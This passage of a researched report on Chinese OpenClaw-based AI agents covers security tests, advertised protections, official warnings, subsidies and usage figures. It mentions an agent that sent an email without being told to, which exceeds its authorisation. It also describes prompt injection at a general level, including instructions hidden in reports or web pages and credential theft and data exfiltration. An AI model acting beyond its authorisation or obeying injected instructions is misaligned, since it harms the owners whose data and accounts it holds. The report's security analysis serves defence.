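| ByteDance's ArkClaw | – | 61 | 29.8% | 75.9% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi K2.5 | 50 | 24.4% | 48.3% | 28.6% | 20.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 | 19.5% | 55.2% | 0% | 0% |
| MiniMax's MaxClaw | – | 33 | 16.1% | 48.3% | 7.1% | 0% |

The paper's own summary gives slightly different overall rates, such as 54.85% for QClaw, because it divides by 206 instead of 205.

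QClaw failed in 12 of the 14 credential cases and 12 of the 15 cases for sending data out. These are the most worrying results in the table, because an attacker who can exploit both weaknesses can steal passwords or keys and send them off the computer. Both categories are small, so a single case changes either rate by about 7 percentage points.

QClaw's high rates may also come partly from the model. Wang and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, although they say it comes with Kimi and lets users switch to DeepSeek, GLM or Qwen. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so very few of QClaw's Chinese users can have had the combination that scored 55%, and their risk may have been higher or lower.

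The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and Kimi Claw, because both ran on Kimi K2.5. The overall attack success rate was 24.4% for OpenClaw and 41.0% for Kimi Claw. In the category for spreading from one computer to others, one attack in 12 succeeded against OpenClaw and eight in 12 against Kimi Claw. Changing OpenClaw's model made a smaller difference, about 5 percentage points overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that security depends on both the model and the software around it, and these results support that conclusion. They also count against switching to a Chinese version for safety.

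Comparisons between the other products are less reliable because the operating systems differed as well as the models. AutoClaw's successful cases include many Windows commands, while the examples for most other products come from Linux.

### What counted as a successful attack

The paper gives no rule for deciding when an attack had succeeded, and its examples include some ordinary actions. It counts AutoClaw as failing one case for printing four short test messages, and other products as failing for showing the computer's network address or listing the services it was running. Some of this information would be useful to an attacker, but it would also help an owner fix a broken internet connection.

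Two of the 13 categories, with 43 cases in total, consist mainly of such looking around. Without them, QClaw's rate drops from 55% to 46%, AutoClaw's from 50% to 41%, and OpenClaw's with GPT-5.4 mini from 20% to 9%. The products still rank in the same order, so the harmless cases raise all the rates but don't explain why QClaw ranks last.

The testers also seem to have typed most of the instructions themselves. Such cases measure whether an agent obeys a harmful order from someone who can already give it orders. A stranger who wants to rob an ordinary user must first get the agent to read text and treat it as an order. The test can't show how often that happens, or how often owners would have noticed and stopped the agent.

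A low rate does not always mean good protection, because a product that refused every request would score zero. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many legitimate jobs each agent completed, so MaxClaw may have strong defences or may just be less capable of long, complicated tasks of any kind.

In another test of OpenClaw, Shan and colleagues found that the program's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios, according to Zheng and colleagues. About 83% therefore succeeded, compared with 20% to 24% in the test by Wang and colleagues. The two teams chose different attacks, and probably different models, so comparing results within one test is more useful than treating either percentage as a general measure of OpenClaw's security.

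Wang and colleagues also undercount the successful attacks on QClaw when it was carrying out actions with its tools. Their results for the five categories in this group add up to 47 successful attacks out of 84, or 56%, but they count 17 and call QClaw's protection at this stage relatively effective. On the higher figure, QClaw was not well protected at any stage.

The paper includes no reply from any of the companies and does not report whether they repaired the faults. Tencent responded to general worries about its lobsters on 25 March, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent responds to safety concerns about "lobster" products* (2026), very probably before the paper appeared. The company's researchers have helped make the original program safer. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Security Advisories* lists 67 faults that the laboratory has disclosed in 21 products, including several that affected OpenClaw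 versions before 2026.4.8. Users of a packaged version get such repairs only after its maker adopts the newer release.

The results also went out of date quickly. OpenClaw's developers issued 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, according to OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0. The test also left out WorkBuddy and DuMate, which later became the main office agents of Tencent and Baidu, and QoderWork, which became the base for Alibaba's.

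### The protections the companies advertised

Zhipu's AutoClaw limits the folders in which the agent works and warns users before important operations. In the test, however, Wang and colleagues found that it could reach and change files outside those folders. Seven out of ten attacks to gain higher privileges on the computer succeeded, but only two of 20 attacks to keep lasting access to it did.

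The value of the warnings is harder to judge from these results. In one of its successful cases, AutoClaw asked for permission before it connected to another computer, and the testers presumably agreed. A wary owner could have refused, so the success rate may understate how useful such a warning is. But many lobster owners had needed help just to install the program and would have had trouble judging the request.

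QClaw had a sandbox from Tencent's PC Manager, which Wang and colleagues describe as strictly isolating the agent from outside risks. QClaw still had the worst overall result, though it is unclear whether the sandbox was on during the test. Even a working sandbox cannot protect the files and accounts that the owner has let the agent use inside it, and people install an agent so that it can use them.

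Kimi Claw's web page blocks user messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the locations of system files. This may partly explain why only two of the 14 attacks on credentials succeeded. But the filter checks only what the user types, so it would not catch instructions in a web page or document that the agent opens later, which is the usual method of prompt injection.

Baidu advertised DuMate's sandbox and its controls over what the agent may do. A company can decide in advance which actions need approval. DuMate was not in the test, so there is no comparable evidence that these measures work better than Zhipu's or Tencent's.

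Security Claw (安全龙虾), the OpenClaw-based agent from the security software company 360, also had a security weakness. In March, people circulated screenshots suggesting that its installer contained a private key, which a website uses to prove its identity to visitors. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the exposed key matched the certificate for the product's web addresses. Someone with the key could set up a convincing imitation of the service, at least until 360 had the certificate cancelled. The match does not show that anyone misused the key.

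A more solid benefit of hosted versions is that a successful attack on a cloud server does not reach the files on the owner's laptop. The cloud-based ArkClaw and MaxClaw also did better in the test than the two desktop programs, QClaw and AutoClaw. Hosting is probably not the main reason, since the original OpenClaw also had low rates.

Cloud companies themselves warn that hosting leaves much of the risk in place. Huawei Cloud's *Preparations* explains that a rented OpenClaw server is separate from the customer's other systems, but that an intruder who takes over the agent can gain full control of the server. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* similarly warns about bad settings and malicious plug-ins. The server may hold the agent's notes, the customer's uploaded documents and the logins for connected accounts. If the customer has connected a work mailbox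 and a calendar, this data could be worth more to a thief than anything on the customer's laptop.

The attack that ByteDance's engineers describe, with instructions hidden in a report, would work just as well on a hosted agent. Their proposed defence, AgentArmor, compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, checks that the steps follow the expected course and looks for confidential data going where it shouldn't. This makes more sense than relying on the model to spot every trick. Alibaba Cloud also says in its *OpenClaw integration guide* that a model alone can't easily defend against prompt injection and data leaks, and it offers a service that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Both companies' warnings are more credible because they sell agents or the servers they run on and so had a reason to play the problem down, although Alibaba also has a security service to sell.

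### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

The large update of August 2026 dealt most directly with installations open to the internet. The setup now stops before changing anything if the chosen settings would put OpenClaw on a network without requiring a login, according to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026). This protects people who don't know what the setting means, who are the most likely to get it wrong.

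TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 also masks requests for passwords and keys, so these credentials never enter the chat history or the text sent to the model. A hidden instruction therefore can't make the model repeat a password, but it could still make the agent misuse an account it is already logged in to.

Users now see where a plug-in comes from before they install it. This helps against imitations of well-known plug-ins, but less against a malicious one that its author publishes openly. The update also restricts the agent's file access to its working folder and adds one-time approvals that expire if a scheduled job starts to behave differently. SiliconANGLE also mentions stronger protection against prompt abuse. The earlier test results can't show how well these changes work, because Wang and colleagues tested older releases.

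The sandbox is still off by default. This matters more than it did in March because the new setup is easy enough for people with no technical knowledge to complete alone. In the spring they had to find someone to do it for them, and a good installer might have explained the risks.

Several people can now share one agent's session, with different rights to read or take part, but the developers warn that these rights are not a security boundary. Sharing an agent within a family or team is therefore suitable only if everyone can be trusted with everything it can reach. A new private mode, Incognito, keeps a conversation out of the usual records on disk, but the model vendor still receives every message, and the agent can still write files and contact outside services. Pogorelec points out that the browser app stores part of past conversations unencrypted to start faster, so another user of the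 same computer might be able to read them.

OpenClaw's announcement contains very little about security. In one of its examples, a man's brother writes to ask which iPad he bought for their father. The man tells his agent to find the answer, and it searches his email for the receipt and sends a reply. This is convenient, but it requires access to private data, a message from someone else and permission to send replies. According to OpenClaw's blog, the developers have since published lessons from an audit by the security company Trail of Bits and a guide to finding security updates.

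Users of Chinese products that run OpenClaw's code get the improvements only if the maker adopts the new version. Tencent had little reason to adopt it for QClaw, because it announced the product's closure less than four weeks after the update.

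## Official warnings, restrictions and local subsidies

Chinese authorities published at least five warnings or sets of advice about OpenClaw in February and March 2026. The only bans applied to certain employees of government agencies and state-owned companies. The public could still use the program, and companies could still sell agents based on it. In the same weeks, several cities and districts offered companies millions of yuan to build things with OpenClaw.

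| Date (2026) | Issuer | Addressed to | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry | Organisations using OpenClaw | Check exposure to the internet, strengthen logins | Advice |
| 10 March | CNCERT | The public | Default settings are unsafe | Advice |
| Reported 11 March | Unnamed authorities | Government agencies, state firms and banks | Do not install on office devices, or ask first | Internal orders |
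| 11 March | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | Users | Six dos and six don'ts | Advice |
| 11 March | Central bank | Financial companies | Be prudent with AI in general | Statement of policy |
| About 13 March | Industrial security research centre | Industrial companies | Risks in design, production and management | Advice |
| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association | Individuals, companies, cloud providers, developers | Guide to safe use | Advice |
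| 8 May | Three central bodies | Government and industry | National policy on agents | Policy document |
| June | National standard | Developers | How agents identify themselves and connect | Technical standard |
| 1 July | Cybersecurity standards committee | Mainly organisations | Guide to deploying and using agents | Guideline |
| July | Industry association | Companies that signed | Protection of personal data | Voluntary pact |
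| 15 July | Five central bodies | Providers of humanlike AI companions | Limits on emotional dependence | Binding; excludes work assistants |
| 4 November | 20 organisations | Companies that signed | Eight commitments on agents | Voluntary pact |

### Advice to the public

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its first warning about OpenClaw on 5 February, after finding people running it with weak security settings. It asked organisations to check what they had exposed to the public internet and to strengthen logins and access controls, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which cites Reuters.

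The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* attributes the regulators' action to a backlash from "lobster victims" after the rush to download OpenClaw. Complaints may well have sped up the March warnings, but the ministry was already worried about OpenClaw when it was still mostly a programmers' tool.

CNCERT, China's national internet emergency response centre, followed with its own warning on the evening of 10 March. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and noted that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click deployment, according to Jiang's *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). It warned that attackers could take over an entire system if OpenClaw was badly configured. Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) notes that CNCERT belongs to the Cyberspace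 Administration of China, the internet regulator. The warnings so far had thus come from two separate parts of the central government.

The next day the industry ministry's National Vulnerability Database published "six dos and six don'ts" for offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading (Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026)). Under these guidelines, users should run the latest official version, expose it to the internet as little as possible and give it only the permissions it needs. They should not use copies from third-party sites, run the program from an administrator account, turn off its logs or install skills that ask for passwords. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the database drew up the advice with security firms and companies that provide agents.

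Some of this was hard to reconcile with what people wanted from an OpenClaw agent. The rule about passwords, taken literally, would exclude many useful skills, such as any that log in to a mailbox. People usually give OpenClaw orders through a chat app, but the database also listed connecting one as a risk, because it could give the agent excessive rights to read, change and delete files.

By 13 March, a research centre for industrial security had also warned factories and other industrial companies about OpenClaw. It said features such as OpenClaw's unclear trust boundaries and persistent memory become dangerous without proper permissions and security checks, according to GMT8 Press' *Release Risk Warning Bulletin for Industrial Sector OpenClaw Applications* (2026).

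CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published a longer guide on Sunday 22 March. It has separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers, Cui reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). The guide advises ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one), according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*. The advice is sound, but someone who had needed help with a terminal was unlikely to set up a virtual machine. The easiest ways to follow it were to buy a second computer or use a hosted version.

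Institutions also issued their own warnings. One Chinese university, for example, warned in a notice that agents misunderstand instructions more often when they run on small or old models, which users might choose to save on tokens.

### Notices to state agencies and banks

Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices (*China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, in The Star). Several had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that someone could check the devices and perhaps remove the software.

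Some of the notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One person told Bloomberg that the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use.

Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the body that supervises state-owned companies replied immediately, so it is unclear how many organisations were involved and who sent the notices. The basic account is still very believable, because several people gave it and the restrictions fit the public warnings of the same week. The Tom's Hardware headline, "China bans OpenClaw from government computers", is too strong, because the restrictions were a mixture of bans and approval requirements.

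Such an order is stronger than CNCERT's advice because an employer can discipline staff who disobey it, but it applies only to that employer's staff. A bank clerk barred from having OpenClaw at work could still use DuClaw at home, unless the employer's notice also covered that.

The central bank, the People's Bank of China, made a milder statement at its annual technology conference on 11 March, calling for financial companies to manage AI in a "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" manner. The statement covered AI in general and encouraged its use as well as caution, though Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate warning.

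### Rules on agents since May

On 8 May, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning body, issued the first national policy on AI agents in general, 《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》 ("Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents"). In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, safety and reliability are "bottom-line requirements", but the document also calls for better models, more data and lower barriers to developing agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports 19 recommended uses.

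The part most relevant to the problems with OpenClaw distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent is doing and have the final say, and the agent must not exceed its authorisation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A company might let its agent sort mail by itself, require it to ask before sending a reply, and leave payments to the user. The email that Zhang Xiantao's JVS Claw agent sent without an order would break the principle that agents must not exceed their authorisation.

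According to China Policy, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, reads the document as support for an earlier programme and expects legislation to follow. He thinks it is aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which now have rules for trials and wider use. It therefore has less force than a law, although a state-owned company would find it hard to ignore. The policy supports creating mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

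A commentary on 环球网 called the Implementation Opinions China's first set of rules made specifically for agents. It cited OpenClaw to show why they were needed, because hidden or misleading instructions could lead such agents to launch cyberattacks. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official described the risks more generally, as leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also repeated an August 2025 target of more than 70% adoption of agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, which made a government ban on OpenClaw agents very unlikely.

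Most of what followed was technical or voluntary. The country's first national standard for connecting agents came in June and gives each agent a kind of digital identity card. According to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), the standard is meant to cut costs and improve security so that more companies will adopt agents.

MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* reported that the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had drafted a guide to open-source "OpenClaw class" agents. The guide TC260 released on 1 July covers agents in general and is probably the finished version of that draft. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, it guides users from assessing an agent before installation to removing it safely, in line with China's existing laws on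 cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* describes it as aimed at organisations. The guide is not legally binding, but a company that leaks its customers' data through an agent is liable under those three laws.

Baidu and other companies also signed a pact on personal data and agents in July, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). On 4 November, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi joined a "self-discipline convention" led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight areas, including better defences and user protection, but also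 wider use of agents in industry. Such general commitments are difficult to check. The academy's plan in March to test agents such as OpenClaw against standards of trustworthiness was more concrete.

The new binding rules that took effect in the summer mostly do not cover OpenClaw-based agents. Regulations on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July, require providers to remind users that they are dealing with a machine and to guard against dependence. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. The Hong Kong China News Agency reported that work assistants without such interaction are outside their scope. An agent that summarises email would be exempt, but it might be covered if its maker also sold it as a companion.

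### What Longgang, Wuxi and other places offered

Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei is headquartered, released ten draft measures on Saturday 7 March, the day after Tencent's installation event. People called them the "Lobster Ten" (龙虾十条). Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) presented them as a way to attract developers and solo entrepreneurs from around the world. The measures also support "one-person companies", in which a founder uses AI for work that would normally need employees.

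The table lists the main sums in the Chinese text of the draft published by the Longgang District government in Shenzhen (深圳市龙岗区). A dash means the draft gives no figure.

| What the support is for | Share of the cost | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Key code for major international communities, skills for Longgang's main industries, or applications that use robots and similar devices | – | 2 million yuan ($289,000) |
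| A company's purchase or development of an OpenClaw system | Up to 40% | 2 million yuan a year |
| Cleaning and labelling data for OpenClaw projects | 50% | – |
| A "lobster box", a storage device with an agent ready to use | 30% of the market price | – |
| Selected OpenClaw projects in manufacturing, government, business parks or healthcare | 30% | 1 million yuan |
| Use of leading Chinese models by companies that make AI-generated content | 30% | 1 million yuan a year |
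| Selected projects that lead their industry | Up to 50% | 4 million yuan |
| Investment in an early-stage one-person company | – | 10 million yuan |

A factory that spent 500,000 yuan on an OpenClaw system could therefore get up to 200,000 yuan back, and would have to spend 5 million to reach the limit. The largest sum, 10 million yuan, is an investment for which the fund would receive shares, so calling it a subsidy is misleading. Individuals running OpenClaw on a laptop would get very little, and the rebate on model fees is only for companies that produce content. But the draft also offered to subsidise "lobster service zones", where anyone could have OpenClaw installed for free.

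Wuxi's high-tech zone, in Jiangsu province, announced measures on 9 March. Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* reports that the zone and a Shenzhen district both offered money, computing power, data and programmes to attract skilled people. Bloomberg described the subsidies in cities "from Shenzhen to Wuxi" as worth millions of yuan. The China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026) cited Wuxi's proposed AI compliance centre as an example of local governments attending to security.

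Other places competed on the size of their offers. Hefei's high-tech zone offered projects vouchers of up to 10 million yuan for computing power, 2 million for using models and 1 million for training data. An AI district in Changzhou set up a fund of 100 million yuan for one-person companies, and Xiaoshan in Hangzhou set aside 50 million yuan and 100 places to live. Longhua district in Shenzhen released a draft policy on 10 March, the day of CNCERT's alert, offering up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

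All these sums are ceilings or budgets, and it is unclear whether any company received money. Longgang's text was a draft for public comment that left the starting date blank, so a founder who moved there in March had no guarantee of a subsidy. Even under a final version, a company would first have to spend its own money on most items, then apply and show the district that it qualified.

### A divided state or a division of labour?

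The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* rightly contrasts the local offers with the national warnings. None of Longgang's ten measures makes support depend on security. The free service zones would have led more people to install OpenClaw without understanding the settings, which was CNCERT's concern. Longgang and Longhua published their drafts within days of the March warnings, and neither the districts nor the national authorities seem to have adjusted their plans in response to the other.

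Alternatively, localities may promote a technology while the central government limits the damage. Chinese cities compete for companies and tax revenue, so they have good reasons to move first. A district can also test on a small scale what would be risky nationwide. The central warnings allowed this, because they explained how to use OpenClaw safely and restricted it only in sensitive places.

The central government was also promoting agents. Longgang's draft cites the national "AI+" programme, which set the 70% target, and a Shenzhen plan for one-person companies. In late April, the central authorities blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent. China Policy takes this as a sign that Beijing considers agents strategically important.

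Local governments had some concern for security. Shenzhen's Futian district ran an agent for its own staff, informally called "Government Lobster". According to Shenzhen Government Online, the district kept the agent within a government network and relied on the existing government cloud for security. This is consistent with a notice that requires approval before use, but would be hard to explain if the state had banned agents from its offices.

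The result therefore fits the description of a division of labour quite well, but there is little evidence that anyone planned it in March. Officials with different jobs were probably reacting to the same craze at the same time, and the May policy later combined their aims in one document. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies with "extraordinary speed", but that people were adopting OpenClaw even faster. That would explain the contradictions without any deep conflict within the state.

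### Whether companies ignored the warnings

Bloomberg wrote that companies from Tencent to JD.com were releasing OpenClaw apps "despite the potential security risks". The dates show that they kept releasing them after the authorities had issued warnings.

| Date (2026) | Official acts | Company releases and events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry's first warning | – |
| 14 February | – | Baidu's main app offers OpenClaw; Alibaba announces CoPaw |
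| 6–9 March | Longgang and Wuxi announce support | Tencent's installation event; ArkClaw; WorkBuddy |
| 10 March | CNCERT's alert; Longhua's draft | AutoClaw; Lobster Universe |
| 11 March | Vulnerability database's advice; report on the internal notices | DuClaw; Xiaoyi Claw |
| 12–13 March | Warning to industrial companies | JVS Claw |
| 17 March | – | Baidu's "family of lobsters"; Alibaba's Wukong |
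| 21–22 March | CNCERT's guide | Another Tencent installation event; DuMate; ClawBot |
| 25 March | – | JVS Claw opens to everyone |
| 2 April | – | Tencent's ClawPro |

All of these releases came after the ministry's warning in February. The products released on 10 and 11 March are weak evidence of defiance, because the companies must have prepared them before CNCERT's alert. Baidu's event on 17 March is better evidence, because it took place six days after the report on the internal notices, which was enough time to postpone it. Tencent was helping people install OpenClaw in Shenzhen on 21 March and released ClawBot the next day.

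ClawBot is also the clearest example of a product that conflicted with the advice, because it connects OpenClaw to a chat app. The owner approves new senders, which makes it harder for a stranger to give the agent orders but does not limit what the agent can do to the owner's files.

None of the notices forbade these products, though. The internal restrictions applied to state employees, and the public advice was about settings and permissions. CNCERT's guide included recommendations for cloud providers and developers, so CNCERT evidently expected them to keep offering OpenClaw. The vulnerability database had worked with agent providers. The database's rule against third-party copies became easier to follow in early April, when an official Chinese mirror site opened, according to DoNews.

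The companies could also argue that their hosted versions were safer because these run on a separate machine, much as CNCERT recommended. The argument was partly self-serving, since cloud companies charge for those machines. It also did not apply to local versions such as QClaw, AutoClaw and DuMate. Baidu released DuMate on the same day that CNCERT released its guide.

Alibaba's DingTalk went further than the public warnings and advised businesses not to install OpenClaw. This was reasonable advice for a company with confidential files and nobody to manage OpenClaw's settings. But DingTalk had its own agent, Wukong, to sell to the same businesses, and other parts of Alibaba were offering OpenClaw on rented servers and in JVS Claw. The advice is therefore better evidence of competition between agents than of compliance with regulators.

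Tencent announced in September that QClaw would close, citing "business development adjustments" (业务发展调整) and not mentioning regulators, according to TechWeb's *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营* (2026). A company might leave official pressure out of such a notice, but pressure is unlikely here because Tencent was moving QClaw's users to WorkBuddy, another agent with access to their files.

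## Who used the agents, for what and for how long

No reliable count exists of how many people in China used OpenClaw or the agents based on it. The published figures count copies of the program that respond to internet scans, visits to desktop software, or users as each company defines them. If someone rented a server for OpenClaw, used it for three days and forgot about it, a scan would count that installation for as long as the server ran. An office worker who opens an agent five times every working day adds about 100 visits a month but is one user.

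### Installations visible from the internet

On 12 March CNBC reported in *Lobster buffet* that China had passed the United States in use of OpenClaw, according to the American security company SecurityScorecard. CFR gives the company's mid-March figures as 85,000 active instances (running copies of the program) in China and 48,900 in the United States.

Internet scans capture only part of the agents' use. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* explains that the company looks for copies exposed to the internet because attackers can find them too. Such a scan mostly finds rented servers with loose settings. It misses laptops behind home routers, where most copies of QClaw and AutoClaw would have been.

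China's lead also predated the report. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found the most visible installations in the United States on 31 January, with China second. But SecurityScorecard's first scan, in February, found more in China than anywhere else, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Either China took the lead within days, a month before the queue at Tencent, or the two companies' methods produce different results.

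Censys and SecurityScorecard use different methods to count installations. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys found 63,070 installations worldwide on 31 March. It compares this with SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 and concludes that exposure had fallen by about 53%. But SecurityScorecard's mid-March figures for China and the United States alone add up to 133,900. Unless half the installations disappeared in two weeks, much of the apparent fall came from switching scanners.

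About half of the installations Censys found were on Chinese clouds, including 14,000 on Tencent's. Tencent had said that more than 100,000 customers had deployed OpenClaw on its Lighthouse servers, so the scan found at most one in seven of them. The others may have stopped using it, or they may have closed it off from the internet, as the authorities advised, but a scan can't distinguish the two.

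### Visits and users

In June, the research company Analysys counted more than 60 million visits to 17 desktop office agents. Zhu (2026) points out in *China's desktop AI* that Analysys's ranking measures activity in the PC programs, not unique users, paying customers or revenue. WorkBuddy's 20.97 million visits could have come from about 21 million people who each opened it once, or from about 200,000 who each opened it five times every working day.

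The table shows these visits beside QuestMobile's monthly user counts and the daily user counts that Tencent and ByteDance announced. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Product | Visits, June | Monthly users, September | Daily users, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's WorkBuddy | 20.97m | 32.35m | Over 10m |
| ByteDance's Trae | 12.79m | – | – |
| ByteDance's Doubao Work | Not yet released | – | Over 8m |
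| Alibaba's QoderWork, part of QwenWork from July | 7.88m | 7.9m | – |
| Baidu's DuMate | – | 9.77m | – |

Trae is a tool for programmers, so even the June ranking compares different kinds of product. ByteDance published its figure for Doubao Work three minutes before Tencent's earnings call on 18 November, and 降噪NoNoise warns that the two companies may count users differently. QuestMobile's figures are hard to compare over time. It reported 7.9 million monthly users for Alibaba's office agent in September but at least 19.3 million in its October report, probably because the later count included more kinds of device.

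Citi's estimate for WorkBuddy is the hardest to believe. The bank's July report, as quoted by Wallstreetcn, gives 20 million monthly users and more than 13 million daily users. If 13 million people had opened WorkBuddy every day, they would have made about 390 million visits in a month, nearly 19 times what Analysys counted in June. Analysys left out phones, which are unlikely to account for so large a gap. Four months later, after rapid growth, Tencent claimed only "over 10 million" users.

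Figures for how long people kept using the agents are less reliable. KrASIA's *Tencent’s WorkBuddy leads office AI race* says that WorkBuddy kept more than 80% of its paying users in the first quarter of 2026. But the public could use WorkBuddy for only the last three weeks of that quarter, and Wallstreetcn notes that the retention figures combine it with CodeBuddy, Tencent's older programming tool. The 80% therefore mainly measures retention among programmers.

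A commentary on 凤凰网 said that QClaw passed several million users within a week of testing, but that regular use then fell quickly and the program sat unopened on many computers. The commentary gives no retention rate, and several million is a surprising number for a limited test. Analysys's count fits the reported drop in use better than the user figure. Tencent's products had 32.6 million visits in June, which leaves about 11.6 million for QClaw and all of Tencent's other desktop agents together. If QClaw had millions of users in March, few of them can have been opening it daily by June.

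Revenue is better evidence of continued use, because people who lose interest tend to stop paying. WorkBuddy's revenue in the third quarter was more than five times that of the second, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：WorkBuddy近七天年化收入超5亿美元，三季度收入是第二季度的5倍以上*. At the rate of the week before the November call, its annual sales would be more than $500 million. Tencent also said that 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers, though a company could count as a customer if only one department had bought the product.

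WorkBuddy was using 100 trillion tokens a day by then, or about 10 million for each daily user. That is enough for about five easy tasks the size of those in the Fudan test, so the average user was giving it real work, or at least leaving it running. But Tencent was earning only about 1.4 US cents per million tokens, so much of the use must have been free or very cheap, and it might shrink if Tencent charged more. Tencent's new AI products, which include more than agents, together reduced its adjusted quarterly profit by at least 15 billion yuan, over four times what WorkBuddy would earn in a year at the November rate.

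### What people did with the agents

CFR lists managing products, automatically answering questions about takeaway orders and translating livestreams among the jobs people gave their OpenClaw agents in the spring. The BBC described a seller whose agent handles up to 200 listings in two minutes. That is 0.6 seconds per listing, too fast for a model to consider each product in turn, so the agent most likely wrote or ran a small program to process the whole list. Repetitive work in a fixed format suits an agent well. We can't tell from the speed alone how many listings needed correcting afterwards, or whether the seller sold more.

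In late November, Wang Guoyin, an employee of the dairy company Mengniu, used the office agent WorkBuddy to build a tool for diagnosing sick cattle, although he had no programming background. He gave it veterinary literature and his own experience of farm work. When a farm worker reports that a cow is eating less, giving less milk or has a temperature of 39.5°C, the agent asks further questions and suggests a diagnosis.

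Mengniu said that the time needed to assess a case had fallen from about a day and a half to two hours, according to the Xinhua report *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (The Express Tribune, 2026). That large a reduction would help a sick cow, but it is a poor measure of labour saved, because much of the day and a half may have been spent waiting for someone with the right knowledge. The company gave no rate of correct diagnoses. The tool also works more like a specialised chatbot than like the OpenClaw agents of March, since it needs no access to anyone's mailbox or files.

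Local governments' efforts to promote one-person companies are much better documented than the companies themselves. CNBC reported that a district of Suzhou offered founders of such companies 30 days of free office space, accommodation and meals, on top of subsidies like Longgang's. CFR mentions companies that employed only OpenClaw agents, but does not name them or report their earnings.

Installation was the largest new business for which there are figures. CFR writes that one Beijing programmer's sideline grew within weeks to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders. These jobs existed because OpenClaw was difficult to set up, and the companies were already making it easier. Computer sales on Tmall, Alibaba's online mall, rose 40% in March as people bought separate machines for their agents.

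The users changed over the year. Students, retirees and office workers had queued in Shenzhen. Later, according to Wallstreetcn, WorkBuddy's fastest-growing groups of users were staff in human resources, administration, operations and finance, and engineers on production lines. Many of them have repetitive paperwork every day. A-Li had no such work and could not think of anything for her OpenClaw agent to do.

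### Working time, output and jobs

It is hard to find evidence that these products changed working time, output or employment, apart from employers' own examples, such as Mengniu's. Most of the surveys measure whether companies have adopted agents. A Shaqiu think tank survey cited by Xinhua found that the share of Chinese enterprises using AI agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. The first figure dates from almost a year before OpenClaw existed, so the survey evidently covers a much wider range of software, and some of the growth would have happened without the lobster craze.

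Xinhua also cites a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 88% of organisations were building agents into their systems but only 24% reported a return on investment across several uses of AI. The 24% figure covers all kinds of AI worldwide, so it isn't a failure rate for Chinese agents. The survey does suggest that companies often adopt the technology before they know what they will gain.

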